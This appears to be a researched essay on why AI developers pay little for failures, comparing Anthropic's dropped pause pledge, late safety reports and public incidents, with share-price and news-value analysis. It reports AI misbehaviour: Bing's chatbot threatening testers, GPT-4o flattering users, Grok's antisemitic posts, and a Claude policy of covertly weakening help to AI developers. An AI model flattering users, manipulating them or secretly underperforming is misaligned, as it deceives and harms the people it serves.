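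In exchange, Anthropic took on two new duties. It must keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it doesn't treat as hard commitments but grades its own progress on. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it estimates the overall danger from its models and explains why the benefits justify it. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which model cards often leave out. An outside expert has to review a report only if it covers a very capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Williams and Freund write that in other cases Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

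#### The company's reasons

Anthropic explained the change mainly as a response to competition. It argued that if it stopped to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful developers would determine how fast the field moved, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It had hoped that its thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act together, but measuring danger proved harder than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low. The tests do not show that the risk is high either, and a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. A company acting alone may also be unable to achieve some of the security that the old policy implied.

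Karnofsky (2026) argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's earlier policy put pressure on the people assessing its models. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to make the weights safe from government hackers in that time without pausing, perhaps for years. Assessors therefore knew that declaring a threshold crossed would be extremely disruptive. A promise that is too hard to keep gives a company a reason not to look closely at whether it applies. Karnofsky is not a neutral judge, since he led the policy's rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

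Karnofsky also says that the old policy, when it worked, relied on embarrassment, because a company that has published a standard will try hard not to fall short of it. He credits this pressure with getting many busy teams to cooperate on filters that stop people from tricking Claude, Anthropic's AI, into helping with weapons. If he is right, concern for its reputation can lead a company to improve safety before any audience reacts, as long as it expects a reaction.

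#### The critics

Major news outlets immediately covered Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, including CNN (Duffy and Eadicicco, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*) and the *Wall Street Journal*. They did so partly because Anthropic was in a public fight with the Pentagon, which CNN mentioned in its headline, and partly because the change was easy to explain. Semafor covered it in three short paragraphs.

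The angriest critics had taken the promise seriously. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in its discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Years earlier Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger now replied that he had meant only that the text was clear, and had not claimed it would never change. Habryka answered that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

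Another commenter wrote that people had chosen careers based on the promise. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably partly true, but he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom. Only private conversations could settle that part of the dispute. But Karnofsky conceded the main point, that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

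Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy. Habryka thought it had always been unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it was better to break the promise openly and in advance than quietly later. Both still thought Anthropic should face consequences. Mowshowitz also disputed that the new policy merely spelled out the old footnote. The footnote had let Anthropic cross a dangerous line after a reckless rival did, whereas the new policy lets it cross first.

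Williams and Freund, who work outside the company, instead warmed to the rewrite as they studied the Risk Reports and the roadmap. They had disliked it at first, mostly because of the lost promise, and they still worried that other developers would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without offering anything in return.

#### Later versions and the pause of November 2026

Any commercial penalty is hard to find. When Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote about Anthropic in June, it was a $965 billion company. It revised the policy four times in the months after the rewrite, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the changes:

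- **2 April (3.1):** Anthropic stated that it may pause even when the policy does not require it to, and clarified its threshold for AI that automates research.
- **29 April (3.2):** It gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.
- **26 May (3.3):** It redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.
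- **8 July (3.4):** It redefined the research threshold again and limited who must see the complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. Previously all staff with regular clearance had to see them.

Anthropic acknowledged that it made the first change in response to readers, but the change did not restore the promise. By version 3.4, the policy included a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments do not cover. The July change to the research threshold could matter more than any of the others. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI progress stayed steady overall, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. It reasons that a steady trend may simply continue, while the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. Few readers could tell whether this makes the policy stricter or looser, and such a change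 is very unlikely to make headlines.

The softer goals have had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its weapons filters, almost three months early. That month the company also added a plan for a policy on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

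Then, on 30 November, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the delay could be extended if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a general halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but now thinks that the field has to slow down.

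The delay complicates both sides of the February argument. Anthropic paused although no promise required it to, which is consistent with Karnofsky's position. But it set the length and conditions itself, and it can end the pause whenever it likes. Mowshowitz had promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost, and six weeks is a borderline case.

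Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, listed earlier that month, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Some investors may have been buying because of weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the rise should not be read as a reward for caution. By then the company was also facing protests and had lost several safety researchers. Those critics were mainly worried about its use of AI to build more capable AI, and less about the promise it had dropped in February.

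### The same developer, two kinds of failure

If we compare reactions to a visible product harm at one company with reactions to a broken risk commitment at another, we can't tell whether a difference comes from the type of failure or from the company. Google and xAI each had both types of failure, so reactions can be compared within each company.

| | Google's images | Google's late card | xAI's images | xAI's late framework |
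|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Full withdrawal in a day | 22 days to a six-page card, about three months to a full report | 6 days to a paywall, 11 to a broader restriction | 102 days after its own deadline |
| Size | About $92 billion of market value, if the images caused the fall | No measurable loss | Access to two countries, plus legal costs | No apparent loss |
| Duration | Five weeks at most for the shares | Occasional criticism over five months | Legal cases still open after eleven months | Occasional criticism over three months |
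| Change in the product | Pictures of people off for six months | None | Partial, with gaps | None |
| Change in practice | Promised, but hard to verify | Outside testers named; card for the next major model published at launch | Little that outsiders can see | Framework and card eventually published |

The visible failures had faster and larger consequences for both Google and xAI. The Google comparison is more informative because nobody was injured in either case. At xAI, the images harmed thousands of people while the late framework harmed nobody, so even a fair audience would have reacted much more strongly to the images.

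How much a fix would hurt the business explained much about the visible failures, but it does not explain Google's late model card. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. If so, it already had most of what it needed for a report, and publishing one would have taken little extra work. Either Google was slow because few people were pressing it to publish, or the tests were incomplete, as Bankston suspected, which would be a worse failure than a late document.

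Changes in practice are the only measure on which broken commitments did not clearly have less effect than visible failures. Google published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it launched the model, in November 2025. The criticism may have contributed, but so may the law, since by then Google had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California had passed Senate Bill 53. The comparison is also slightly biased against visible failures, because anyone can see when a company fixes a late report by publishing it, while better testing of an image tool happens out of public view.

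Two other developers also had both a visible product failure and a lapse in safety reporting. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. That same month, it updated GPT-4o so that it praised and agreed with nearly anything users told it, which they could see in their own conversations. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* recounts that OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days.

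The Anthropic case is more surprising because nobody was hurt, there was no picture, and the problem was a policy in a document that most people never open. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5. Its system card included a policy under which the model would give weaker help to people developing advanced language models, without telling them. Willison (2026) describes a "huge outcry". Within two days Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the restriction visible, but kept it in place. Many of the people who do read system cards are developers who pay for the product, and this policy affected their own work.

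This fits the idea that punishment depends on whether the victims can hurt the company financially. Salience explains it less well, at least if salience means a shocking image or a sad story. A missing safety report, by contrast, takes nothing away from customers, who still get the model and may even get it sooner.

### Did these failures deserve a stronger reaction?

Audiences arguably had little to punish. Nobody has traced an injury to Gemini's late card, GPT-4.1's missing report or xAI's late framework. When Google published its full results, they placed the model below all of its danger thresholds. Anthropic's new policy may also be better than its old one. Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company would not follow, and Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

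Judging a late safety report by whether anyone was injured relies on hindsight. For three weeks after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, nobody outside the company knew what the tests had found. A safety report is useful because it lets people object before anyone is hurt, and they lose that chance if they wait for an injury. The three-week delay probably added little danger because Google was testing the model itself, but never publishing a report is more serious.

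The independent experts *Fortune* quoted about Gemini were all critical, though reporters tend to call people who have complaints. Their criticism counts against the idea that the public ignored the lapse because the commitment was worthless. Informed outsiders were much more divided about OpenAI's clause on competitors and Anthropic's rewrite, so a mild reaction to those changes is easier to defend.

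Even a change for the better can deserve a penalty if people relied on the old promise. If companies can break promises without consequence, rivals, governments and prospective employees have no reason to believe the next one. But Karnofsky sees a danger in treating every revision as a betrayal, because companies will then be afraid to admit mistakes and will keep bad policies. They might also promise less, or write promises so vague that nobody can show they were broken.

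One way to reconcile these views is to punish companies according to how they depart from a promise. A company that announces a change in advance and gives its reasons would be punished less than one that misses a deadline without comment. By that standard xAI behaved worst and Anthropic best, but Anthropic got more press attention. Its announcement became national news, partly because of its fight with the Pentagon, while xAI's silence drew attention from a watchdog group, a technology website and a few researchers at rival firms. A developer that studied these two cases would conclude that missing a deadline quietly is safer than explaining a change of policy.

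## Why do some visible failures cost developers so little?

Developers face few consequences for quietly missing a deadline because hardly anyone notices. But some failures that millions of people noticed also did little damage to the companies responsible. Five of the best known, from 2023 to 2025, came from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and all four companies kept growing afterwards.

### Bard and Bing, February 2023

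Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which a telescope in Chile had taken in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, a loss of about $100 billion, while the S&P 500 fell 1.1%:

AR = −7.7% − (−1.1%) = −6.6%

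The index is an imperfect benchmark. Brattle warns in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) that an index may itself react to the AI news under study. Alphabet made up roughly 3% of the S&P 500, so its fall accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of the index's decline. That correction is small, but other technology shares may have moved on the same news.

The mistake was probably not the main reason Alphabet's shares fell. Microsoft had presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot on 7 February, and Google's event in Paris the next day revealed little. Alphabet's shares had risen more than 4% the day before the fall, and they dropped another 4% the day after it, with no new mistake to explain the loss. Investors seem to have been assessing whether Google could defend its search business.

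Microsoft's demonstration also contained mistakes. The engineer Dmitri Brereton checked it and found that the chatbot had misreported figures from the accounts of the clothing company Gap. Microsoft's share price had no drop comparable to Google's. Google had a near-monopoly in search to lose, while Microsoft had about 3% of the market and much more to gain than to lose.

Alphabet's shares were back above their old price by early April and ended 2023 up 58%. Google kept more than 90% of the world's searches. Bard had no users to lose in February because Google did not open it to the public until 21 March.

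Bing's chatbot soon embarrassed Microsoft by insulting and threatening some of its testers in long conversations. On 16 February Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, published a two-hour exchange in which the chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The next day Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. Users complained, and Microsoft began to relax the limit within a week.

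On 8 March Microsoft announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users. The new chatbot and its publicity had brought people in, and some may have come because of the hostile chats. Most people use whichever search engine came with their device, so Bing's low share of searches at the end of the year, about 3.4%, is not evidence that users punished Microsoft for the chats.

Bing's launch also involved a lapse in safety procedure that became public much later. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then admitted it after the article appeared. The admission drew far less attention than Roose's column had.

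### Glue on pizza, May 2024

On 14 May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, short AI-written answers above its search results, to everyone in the United States. Within ten days people were sharing screenshots of the worst ones. One answer recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. Another recommended eating a small rock every day, an idea that came from the satirical website The Onion.

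Google kept AI Overviews running. On 30 May its head of search, Liz Reid, announced more than a dozen changes, including relying less on satire and forum posts. She wrote that AI Overviews had broken Google's content policies in fewer than one in every seven million searches in which they appeared. But an answer can be wrong without breaking a content policy, and Google gave no figure for wrong answers.

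Google's search revenue rose 14% from a year earlier in the quarter that included the episode. By July 2025 AI Overviews had more than two billion monthly users, but this is weak evidence that people had forgiven the mistakes. Google puts the answers at the top of the page and offers no setting to switch them off, so anyone who searches may count as a user. Revenue is a better guide because unhappy people could have searched elsewhere, but it also depends on how much advertisers want to spend.

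The underlying fault persisted. In January 2026 the *Guardian* found misleading health advice in AI Overviews, including advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid fatty food, the opposite of what specialists recommend. Google removed some of the answers the newspaper had criticised.

### The flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Users posted examples in which ChatGPT praised absurd business plans and congratulated someone on giving up their medication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying" on 27 April, and the company began withdrawing the update the next day.

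OpenAI then published an unusually detailed explanation. It had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But users seemed to like it in small trials, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it released the model. It promised that such problems could block future launches.

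ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and about 700 million in early August. If five million people had left in disgust, nobody outside the company could have seen it in those figures. Revenue growth would also have hidden the loss, since annualized revenue rose from $5.5 billion in December 2024 to $10 billion in June.

Customers are unlikely to punish a fault they enjoy, and a chatbot that agrees with people can please them while harming them. Many of OpenAI's customers may not have wanted to leave. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people demanded the old model back that OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. Some of the people who complained missed its warmth.

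Several of the families suing OpenAI blame GPT-4o's flattery in general, not just the update that was withdrawn after a few days, so it is also too simple to say that nobody was hurt. Adam Raine died two weeks before that update came out, so withdrawing it could not have removed whatever fault his parents blame.

### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

Grok caused an outcry in May 2025 when it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and began publishing the instructions it gives the chatbot. In early July, xAI added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler".

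xAI deleted posts and stopped Grok's written replies the same day, and it launched a new model, Grok 4, the day after. On 12 July it apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior". It explained that some instructions, live for 16 hours, had led Grok to echo the posts it was replying to, even extremist ones.

Two days after the apology, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI had received one in June. The posts were not bad enough to stop xAI's deal, but the deal is weak evidence that officials forgave the company, because defence purchases take months to arrange and the $200 million is a ceiling.

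xAI apparently did lose some business elsewhere because of the posts. *Wired* reported in August that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the federal government, had planned to offer Grok to agencies but dropped it after the posts. In late September the GSA signed a deal with xAI at 42 cents per agency. *Wired* had also reported that the White House wanted Grok back, so political support may explain the reversal better than fading anger.

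Grok's sexualised images did not put investors off for long, if at all. In January 2026, xAI announced it had raised $20 billion, the same week that regulators were asking about the images. On 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, said Grok would soon run on the military's networks.

### What AI incidents cost in share-price studies

Famous cases like these may not be typical, so a systematic measure of what incidents cost would be useful. Alfi and Cone (2026) write in *Mapping the unknown* that nobody knows the total because nobody tracks it consistently.

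The largest estimated loss comes from banking. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found that five American firms had an average short-term abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents, about three times Alphabet's abnormal loss on the day of the Bard story.

An average of five can depend almost entirely on one firm. If one of them had collapsed and lost 85%, the other four need only have lost about 5% each to produce the same result. The usual 95% confidence interval for a mean of five observations is

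mean ± 2.78 × s/√5

where s is the standard deviation of the five returns. If s were 20 percentage points, the interval would run from about −46% to +4%, which includes no effect at all.

The five firms also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than firms without incidents. The incidents might have caused these problems, but firms already in trouble might also have more incidents, or investors who are quicker to sell. Durongkadej and colleagues measured a three-day loss of only 0.13% for the financial industry as a whole. Their study is a reason to think an AI failure can badly hurt a financial firm, but the 21% should not be used as a typical cost.

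Investors also seem to react less to failures they expected. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang that share prices fall less after an incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Presumably, investors had allowed for the risk when they valued the shares.

Company size could produce the same pattern. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents with the reports that companies file with American securities regulators. Half of the incidents were of a type the company had disclosed before or soon after the incident, and eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Tesla, accounted for 87% of that half. The financial loss from a single bad chatbot answer is trivial next to Alphabet's revenue, whether or not Alphabet had disclosed the risk.

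Warnings have also become so common that investors may learn little from them. The share of S&P 500 companies that list AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025). More companies cited damage to reputation (38%) than any other risk.

Investors may have priced in some AI failures before they happened. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied American shares in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies with poor ratings for environmental, social and governance practices did 4 percentage points worse than those with good ratings, mainly because of social matters such as data privacy. Analysts revised their profit forecasts similarly for both groups. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors wanted a higher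 return for holding companies more exposed to a rare but costly AI failure. If so, a later failure should move prices less, because they already reflect part of the loss. But the study left out technology firms, so its result may not apply to Google or Microsoft.

The type of failure also seems to matter. Song, Deng and Wang (2025), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, compared market reactions to several types of AI service failure and found the smallest reaction to fairness failures. Grok's antisemitic posts and Gemini's pictures arguably both belong in that group, although Alphabet's fall after the pictures was large.

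### How companies respond to recorded incidents

A company that faces little pressure over a failure can also say little about it. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures, have tried since 2023 to record how developers respond. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied the database's 962 incidents and found that editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 of the incidents, as responses.

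Only five of the 163 reports, about 3%, counted as company responses under the database's own definition, which requires an official public response from whoever built or ran the system. Many of the rest described what victims, parents or legislators did, and others quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist. The five included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages in 2016, and Google's statement about Gemini's pictures. The companies said they would learn from what had happened but did not say what they would do differently. OpenAI published a much better explanation of its flattering update after the researchers had collected their data.

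These records also count against the idea that punishment depends on how easily people can assign blame. The same organisation had built and deployed the system, leaving no doubt about whom to blame, in 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a tagged response. Nobody knew who had built or deployed the system in 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with a response. Most of those cases involved deepfakes, and the lack of anyone to hold responsible seems to have driven victims and politicians to demand new laws. The percentages are rough because only 48 incidents had the response tag and editors applied it loosely.

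Richards and colleagues also suspect that companies take organisations more seriously than ordinary users. Microsoft wrote a blog post when Tay offended the public, but opened a formal inquiry within a month when another of its products harmed an organisation. Two cases from one company are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the British finding that firms are punished for wronging people who can hurt them financially.

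An announced response may never happen. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, classified the responses in 6,893 incident records and had to add a category for avoidance and denial to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk. They relied on news articles and didn't check whether anyone had carried out the promised fixes or whether the fixes had worked.

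### Four reasons for a low cost

A visible failure might do a developer little harm because the company fixed it quickly, nobody suffered a lasting injury, people expected little of a new product, or the public lost interest. Most of the five cases fit several of these explanations.

| | First fix | Lasting injury | Age of the product | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard's error | None needed before release | None | Not yet released | Share price recovered in two months |
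| Bing's hostile chats | Limits one day after Roose's column | None known | Under two weeks | 100 million daily users within a month |
| AI Overviews | Restrictions in about a week | None known | Under two weeks | Two billion monthly users in 14 months |
| Flattering GPT-4o | Withdrawal began in three days | Disputed | Over two years | 700 million weekly users in just over three months |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Same day | None known | 20 months | Pentagon contract in six days |

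The best-supported explanation is that these failures caused no lasting injury. Developers are still in court over deaths linked to chatbots and over Grok's sexualised images. An injured person can sue, and a lawsuit continues after the public has lost interest. But Alphabet's shares fell sharply after both Bard's error and Gemini's pictures, although neither injured anyone. Injury therefore seems to affect how long the consequences for a developer last more than how severe they are in the first few days.

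Low expectations of a new product can't be the whole explanation, since ChatGPT and Grok were both well established when they failed. Expectations of the company may matter more. Investors demanded more of Google than of Microsoft in February 2023, and people who chose Grok knew that xAI advertised it as less restrained than its rivals. Even the comparison between Bard and Bing is imperfect, because Google also had more to lose.

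The effect of a quick fix is hard to isolate because minor faults are often easy to fix and unlikely to injure anyone. The best test would be a visible fault that a company left in place. Google's AI Overviews are the closest example. Google fixed the silliest answers, but the feature was still giving bad medical advice twenty months later, and its use kept growing. This suggests a product can keep its users without a complete fix, at least when people can't switch it off.

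If punishment depends on attention, it should end when the news coverage does, whether or not the company has solved the problem. Reporters have a steady supply of other failures to cover. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 109 new entries in the AI Incident Database from February to April 2026, though many described older events. Grok is the most suggestive case, because it caused three outcries in nine months and the first two did not stop officials from buying it. Its return to the government's list is not good evidence of fading attention, because the White House was pushing for it.

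The people who objected to these failures often had no way to punish the company. This may be the most important feature of these cases, and none of the four reasons covers it. Jewish users of X had no say in the Pentagon's purchases. People who laughed at the glue recipe kept using Google, and many ChatGPT customers liked being flattered. This pattern fits the explanation based on financial power better than the one based on salience, since all five failures were easy to see.

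Developers could settle much of the argument by publishing daily usage and cancellation figures for the period around each incident, but they seldom even tell investors that an incident has happened. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied.

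## What makes an AI safety failure news?

Companies rarely report their own AI failures, so most people hear about one only if a journalist covers it or someone posts it online. Since the 1960s, researchers have studied how journalists choose stories, and their findings suggest that journalists are much more likely to cover an offensive picture than a reworded risk commitment.

### How journalists choose stories

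Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, proposed twelve factors that make an event more likely to become news. Eight come from the psychology of perception, and Galtung and Ruge expected them to apply in any culture. The other four are whether an event involves elite nations, elite people, named individuals or bad outcomes, and they were confident of these only for the West.

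Two of the perception factors, frequency and clarity, matter a lot for safety documents. Frequency is the time an event takes to unfold. Daily newspapers favour events that start and finish between two issues, so they report a murder but don't report the building of a dam until its opening ceremony. Clarity means they also favour events with one obvious meaning over events that people can read in several ways. Bad news does well on both factors, since a house takes months to build but an hour to burn down, and everyone agrees that the fire is bad.

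Galtung and Ruge suggested giving an event one point for each factor. The higher the total, the more likely the event is to become news, and an event that is weak on one factor can make up for it on another. If six points were enough, an event could score exactly six in

12! / (6! × 6!) = 924

different ways, so no single factor is essential. They also expected journalists to exaggerate whatever made a story newsworthy in the first place.

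Galtung and Ruge arrived at most of this by reasoning. They tested some of its consequences on 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers, but did not observe journalists at work. For *What is news?* (2016), Harcup and O'Neill read 711 lead stories from ten British newspapers and recorded which of ten "news values" each one had. Bad news was the most common, in 62% of the stories, followed by surprise (49%) and entertainment (47%). Powerful people or institutions featured in 30%. They then added five values to the list, including conflict, striking pictures or video, and "shareability", meaning that people are likely to pass the story on.

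These percentages describe only the stories that newspapers printed. If 62% of the stories that editors rejected were also bad news, editors would have no preference for it. That seems unlikely, but a study of published stories cannot rule it out.

### An offensive poster and a revised threshold

Here are two invented stories about the same well-known AI company. In the first, a town council asks the company's image generator for a Remembrance Day poster, and it produces a picture of soldiers grinning and taking selfies among the graves. A veteran posts it online. In the second, the company edits its safety framework, which had required stronger safeguards for any model that could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. The new version requires them only if the model gives more help than rival models already do.

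The first six criteria below come from Harcup and O'Neill, and the last two from Galtung and Ruge.

| Criterion | Offensive poster | Revised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Veterans against the company | A few researchers object |
| Bad news | An insult to the dead | Perhaps a higher chance of a disaster |
| Surprise | Nobody expects selfies in a war cemetery | Companies revise these documents often |
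| Pictures | The poster itself | A screenshot of a paragraph |
| Shareability | Causes instant anger or laughter | Needs an explanation first |
| Powerful people or organisations | A famous company | The same famous company |
| Frequency | Over in a day | Any effect may take years |
| Clarity | One obvious meaning | Could be reckless or sensible |

The poster meets all eight criteria, while the threshold clearly meets only one, the involvement of a powerful company, and partly meets a second, conflict.

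The main reason a weakened risk commitment draws little anger is probably that people can disagree about whether the change is bad. The company could argue that withholding help that people can get elsewhere protects nobody. A critic could answer that if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Until a reporter decides who is right, readers have no clear reason to be angry.

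Reporting on a changed threshold also takes time, because a reporter has to compare two versions of a technical document and find an independent expert who has read both. Harcup and O'Neill cite research by Sigurd Allern, who argued that newsrooms tend to avoid stories that are expensive to pursue and to take up well-prepared press releases. The company's announcement costs nothing to use, and it may well describe the change as a clarification.

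A missing report is even harder to cover because there is no event to write about. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card for 22 days, and reporters had to produce the story themselves by asking Google where the card was.

The point system also helps explain the governance stories that became news. Neither Anthropic's dropped promise to pause nor Meta's rules for its chatbots came with a picture, but both had a clear meaning and plenty of conflict or bad news. But points are easy to award once you know which stories made the news. A fairer test would be to have people score safety stories in advance and then count the articles about each one.

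### From coverage to public concern

Coverage matters to a developer only if it affects someone. The best-known theory of how it does so is agenda-setting, which Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced in a 1972 paper. In autumn 1968, during the American presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much attention nine newspapers, magazines and television programmes gave to each campaign issue.

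The voters' priorities matched the media's almost perfectly. Across five main issues, the correlation was 0.967 for prominent news items and 0.979 for minor ones (1 is a perfect match). Five issues are few, but even 0.967 would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. Later comparisons are a more realistic guide, and the correlation was 0.5 or higher in most of them.

The correlation doesn't show whether coverage shaped voters' concerns, since editors might have been covering what voters already cared about. Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder tested this in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982). They paid people to watch the evening news for several days and secretly added stories on a chosen problem to some groups' programmes. People who saw additional reports on weaknesses in America's defences came to rate defence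 as a more important problem.

The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in the 1960s that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" at telling them what to think about. If reporters write about offensive pictures and rarely about safety frameworks, agenda-setting predicts that people will rank offensive pictures higher among AI's problems, but not that they will think worse of the company that made them.

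### Why attention fades

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described what happens after a problem has caught the public's attention. His essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*, divides the "issue-attention cycle" into five stages:

1. **Pre-problem:** The problem exists and may alarm experts, but the public pays little attention.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm:** A dramatic event alarms people, who are confident that society can solve the problem.
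3. **Realising the cost of progress:** People learn that a solution would be expensive and would require some of them to give things up.
4. **Gradual decline of interest:** People become discouraged or bored, or they feel threatened by the solution. Often another problem is entering its second stage.
5. **Post-problem:** The problem gets only occasional attention, but the laws and agencies that it inspired remain.

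Downs expected concern to fade for problems with three features: most people do not suffer from them, the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. Simonpoli (2023) applies the first feature to racism and sexism, where the majority is not regularly reminded of the problem by its own suffering. Downs thought concern about the environment would fade more slowly than most because pollution was visible, affected nearly everyone and could be blamed on rich companies.

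Severe AI risks have the first two features. Nobody has yet suffered the disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, and hundreds of millions of people like using the products. But AI companies are rich enough to be cast as villains, and the prospect of a catastrophe is dramatic, so AI risk as a whole can reach the second stage, as it did in September 2026. The wording of capability thresholds has mostly stayed in the first stage, where experts worry and few others notice.

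Short-lived attention can still have lasting effects if it leads to a law. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested Downs's theory on American government organisations and found that they were busiest during the peak of public concern or just after it. The investigations and bans that followed Grok's sexualised images fit this pattern, and the bans stay in force when people lose interest. But if only reputation enforces a voluntary commitment, the pressure on the company to keep it disappears when attention fades.

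### What AI coverage is about

These theories would lead us to expect the press to cover visible harms and ignore distant dangers. That is only half right. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used an AI model to find and classify negative effects of AI in 12,385 news articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. In American outlets the leading subjects were:

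- social, economic and environmental harm, such as inequality, in 37% of articles;
- deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, in 31%;
- discrimination and toxic content, in 20%;
- failures of AI systems themselves, including dangerous capabilities and loss of control, also in 20%.

An article could count in more than one category. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it was the least common category across the six countries, at 9%. The sample ends in the month of the first lawsuit over Character.AI, so that share has probably grown since. The researchers also had to exclude most paywalled articles, which may include much of the specialist coverage.

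*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same team, looked at existential risk separately in 16,312 articles from 27 countries, a sample that overlaps with the other one. About 7% of the articles mentioned threats to humanity's survival or a loss of control over AI, so news outlets were evidently willing to discuss distant catastrophe. About 8% mentioned unsafe content, a category that includes child abuse material, harassment and fake nudes. The model put roughly 15% of a test sample in clearly wrong categories, so the gap between 7% and 8% is too small to be meaningful.

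The press therefore reports future harms as well as present ones when the story is dramatic and easy to understand. A famous scientist's warning of human extinction is both, since the harm is as large as possible and the warning fits in one sentence. A company that changes its test for extra safeguards may be dealing with the same danger, but the change isn't dramatic. Coverage then leaves out the procedure that connects the danger to a particular company's conduct, which is the only thing the company can be punished for.

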